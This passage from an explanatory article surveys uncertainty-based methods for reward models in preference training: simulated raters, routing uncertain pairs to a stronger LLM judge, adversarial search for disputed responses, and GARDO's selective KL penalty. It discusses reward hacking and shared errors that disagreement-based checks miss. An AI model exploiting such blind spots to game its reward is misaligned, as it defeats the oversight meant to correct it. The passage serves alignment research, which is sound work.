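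The main reason to doubt that savings of 90% would carry over to people is that the raters were simulated. Their choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, although they were noisy enough that two labels for the same pair agreed only about 62% of the time in the 2024 experiment. The same simulated rater also later judged the results. A model that learns ten times as efficiently from a biased person could also learn the bias sooner.

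### Asking a stronger judge

The system can also send its questions to another model. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025; not the group that developed PET) used an 8-billion-parameter reward model for most comparisons and sent the uncertain ones to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before judging.

The reward model reads both responses together and predicts the difference in reward, so no arbitrary constant for each prompt distorts the uncertainty. It estimates uncertainty with a version of the Bayesian last layer that first passes the network's features through random cosine functions, which makes the uncertainty depend on how far a pair is from the training data. The next table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a test in which style often favors the wrong answer.

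| Share sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Sending the most uncertain 44% of the pairs achieved 69% of the possible improvement, while sending a random 44% achieved about 45%.

The benefit was less clear when Xu and colleagues used the combined system to train a policy. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended instructions, the policy's win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 29.8% when the judge decided the most uncertain 18% of pairs, and 28.5% when it decided a similar number of randomly chosen pairs. When the judge decided about 6% of pairs, chosen at random, the win rate was 26.5%, lower than with no judge, so differences of one or two points could easily be chance.

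The choice of uncertainty signal also matters. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested rules for choosing which quarter of 500 prompts should get a more reliable check. Choosing the prompts with the smallest gaps between the judge's scores captured 5% of the gain from ideal choices. Asking the judge for a range around each score and choosing the prompts with the widest ranges captured 26%. A small gap can mean that two responses are equally good, in which case the more reliable check adds little.

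### Using disagreement during training

Developers can also search for responses that reward models disagree about, instead of waiting for the policy to produce them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) does this and trains the reward model on the responses it finds. In the earlier example of five reward models, such a search might find response B, which four models scored at 4 and one at −2. If B is bad, training on it corrects the four models that scored it highly.

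The search still needs a label for each response. If a person provides it, the method is a way of asking for feedback. If the developer instead assumes that a response with a high score and strong disagreement is bad, the method needs no human effort but also teaches the reward model to reject good responses that are unusual.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, trained image generators and used disagreement between reward models to decide where to hold back, applying the KL penalty only to the most uncertain images, about 10% of each batch. For each image, they calculated the share of the batch it beat on the proxy reward, then subtracted the average share it beat according to two other reward models. Suppose the proxy measures whether a sign in the image is legible. An image that beats 95% of the batch on legibility, but only 30% and 40% on the other two measures, has an uncertainty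 of 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. Because the method compares ranks, differences in the scale or zero point of the scores don't affect the result.

He and colleagues report that penalizing this small share was enough to prevent reward hacking. The method avoids a weakness of the ordinary KL penalty, which also holds back images whose rewards are reliable. However, the three measures judge different qualities, so a high value doesn't always indicate a lack of data. For example, a plain image with a perfectly legible sign could receive the penalty. He and colleagues also replace the reference model from time to time with a recent copy of the policy. This lets the policy keep improving, but errors that escape the penalty can accumulate.

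### Errors that raise no question

All these methods depend on the system detecting its own uncertainty. When reward models all overrate a response in the same way, they don't disagree about it, so methods that rely on disagreement won't select it for labelling, find it in a search or penalize it. Xu and colleagues' single reward model instead measures how unfamiliar a response is, so it could send an overrated response to the judge if the response is unusual, but not if it resembles the training data.

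Asking more questions doesn't help if the robot's candidate rewards don't include the true one. Mindermann and colleagues tested this by giving the simulated designer a true reward with interactions between features, while the robot considered only linear rewards. The robot became confident, with low entropy over its candidates, but its regret in new environments stayed high. Likewise, the robot that perceives lava only as a mixture of colours would have no reason to ask about it.

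Choosing some questions without regard to disagreement is a partial remedy. Melo and colleagues' method does this to some extent by preferring new prompts, as ReQueST did by asking about unfamiliar behaviour. Random checks go further, since they can also find errors on ordinary-looking responses. If a shared error affects 2% of responses, 200 random checks have a 98% chance of including at least one case. Checking the policy's own responses during training should take fewer checks, because optimization makes the overrated responses more common. For instance, someone reading 20 answers from Eisenstein and colleagues' policies would probably have noticed how many were lists, but would still have had to decide whether the lists were a fault.
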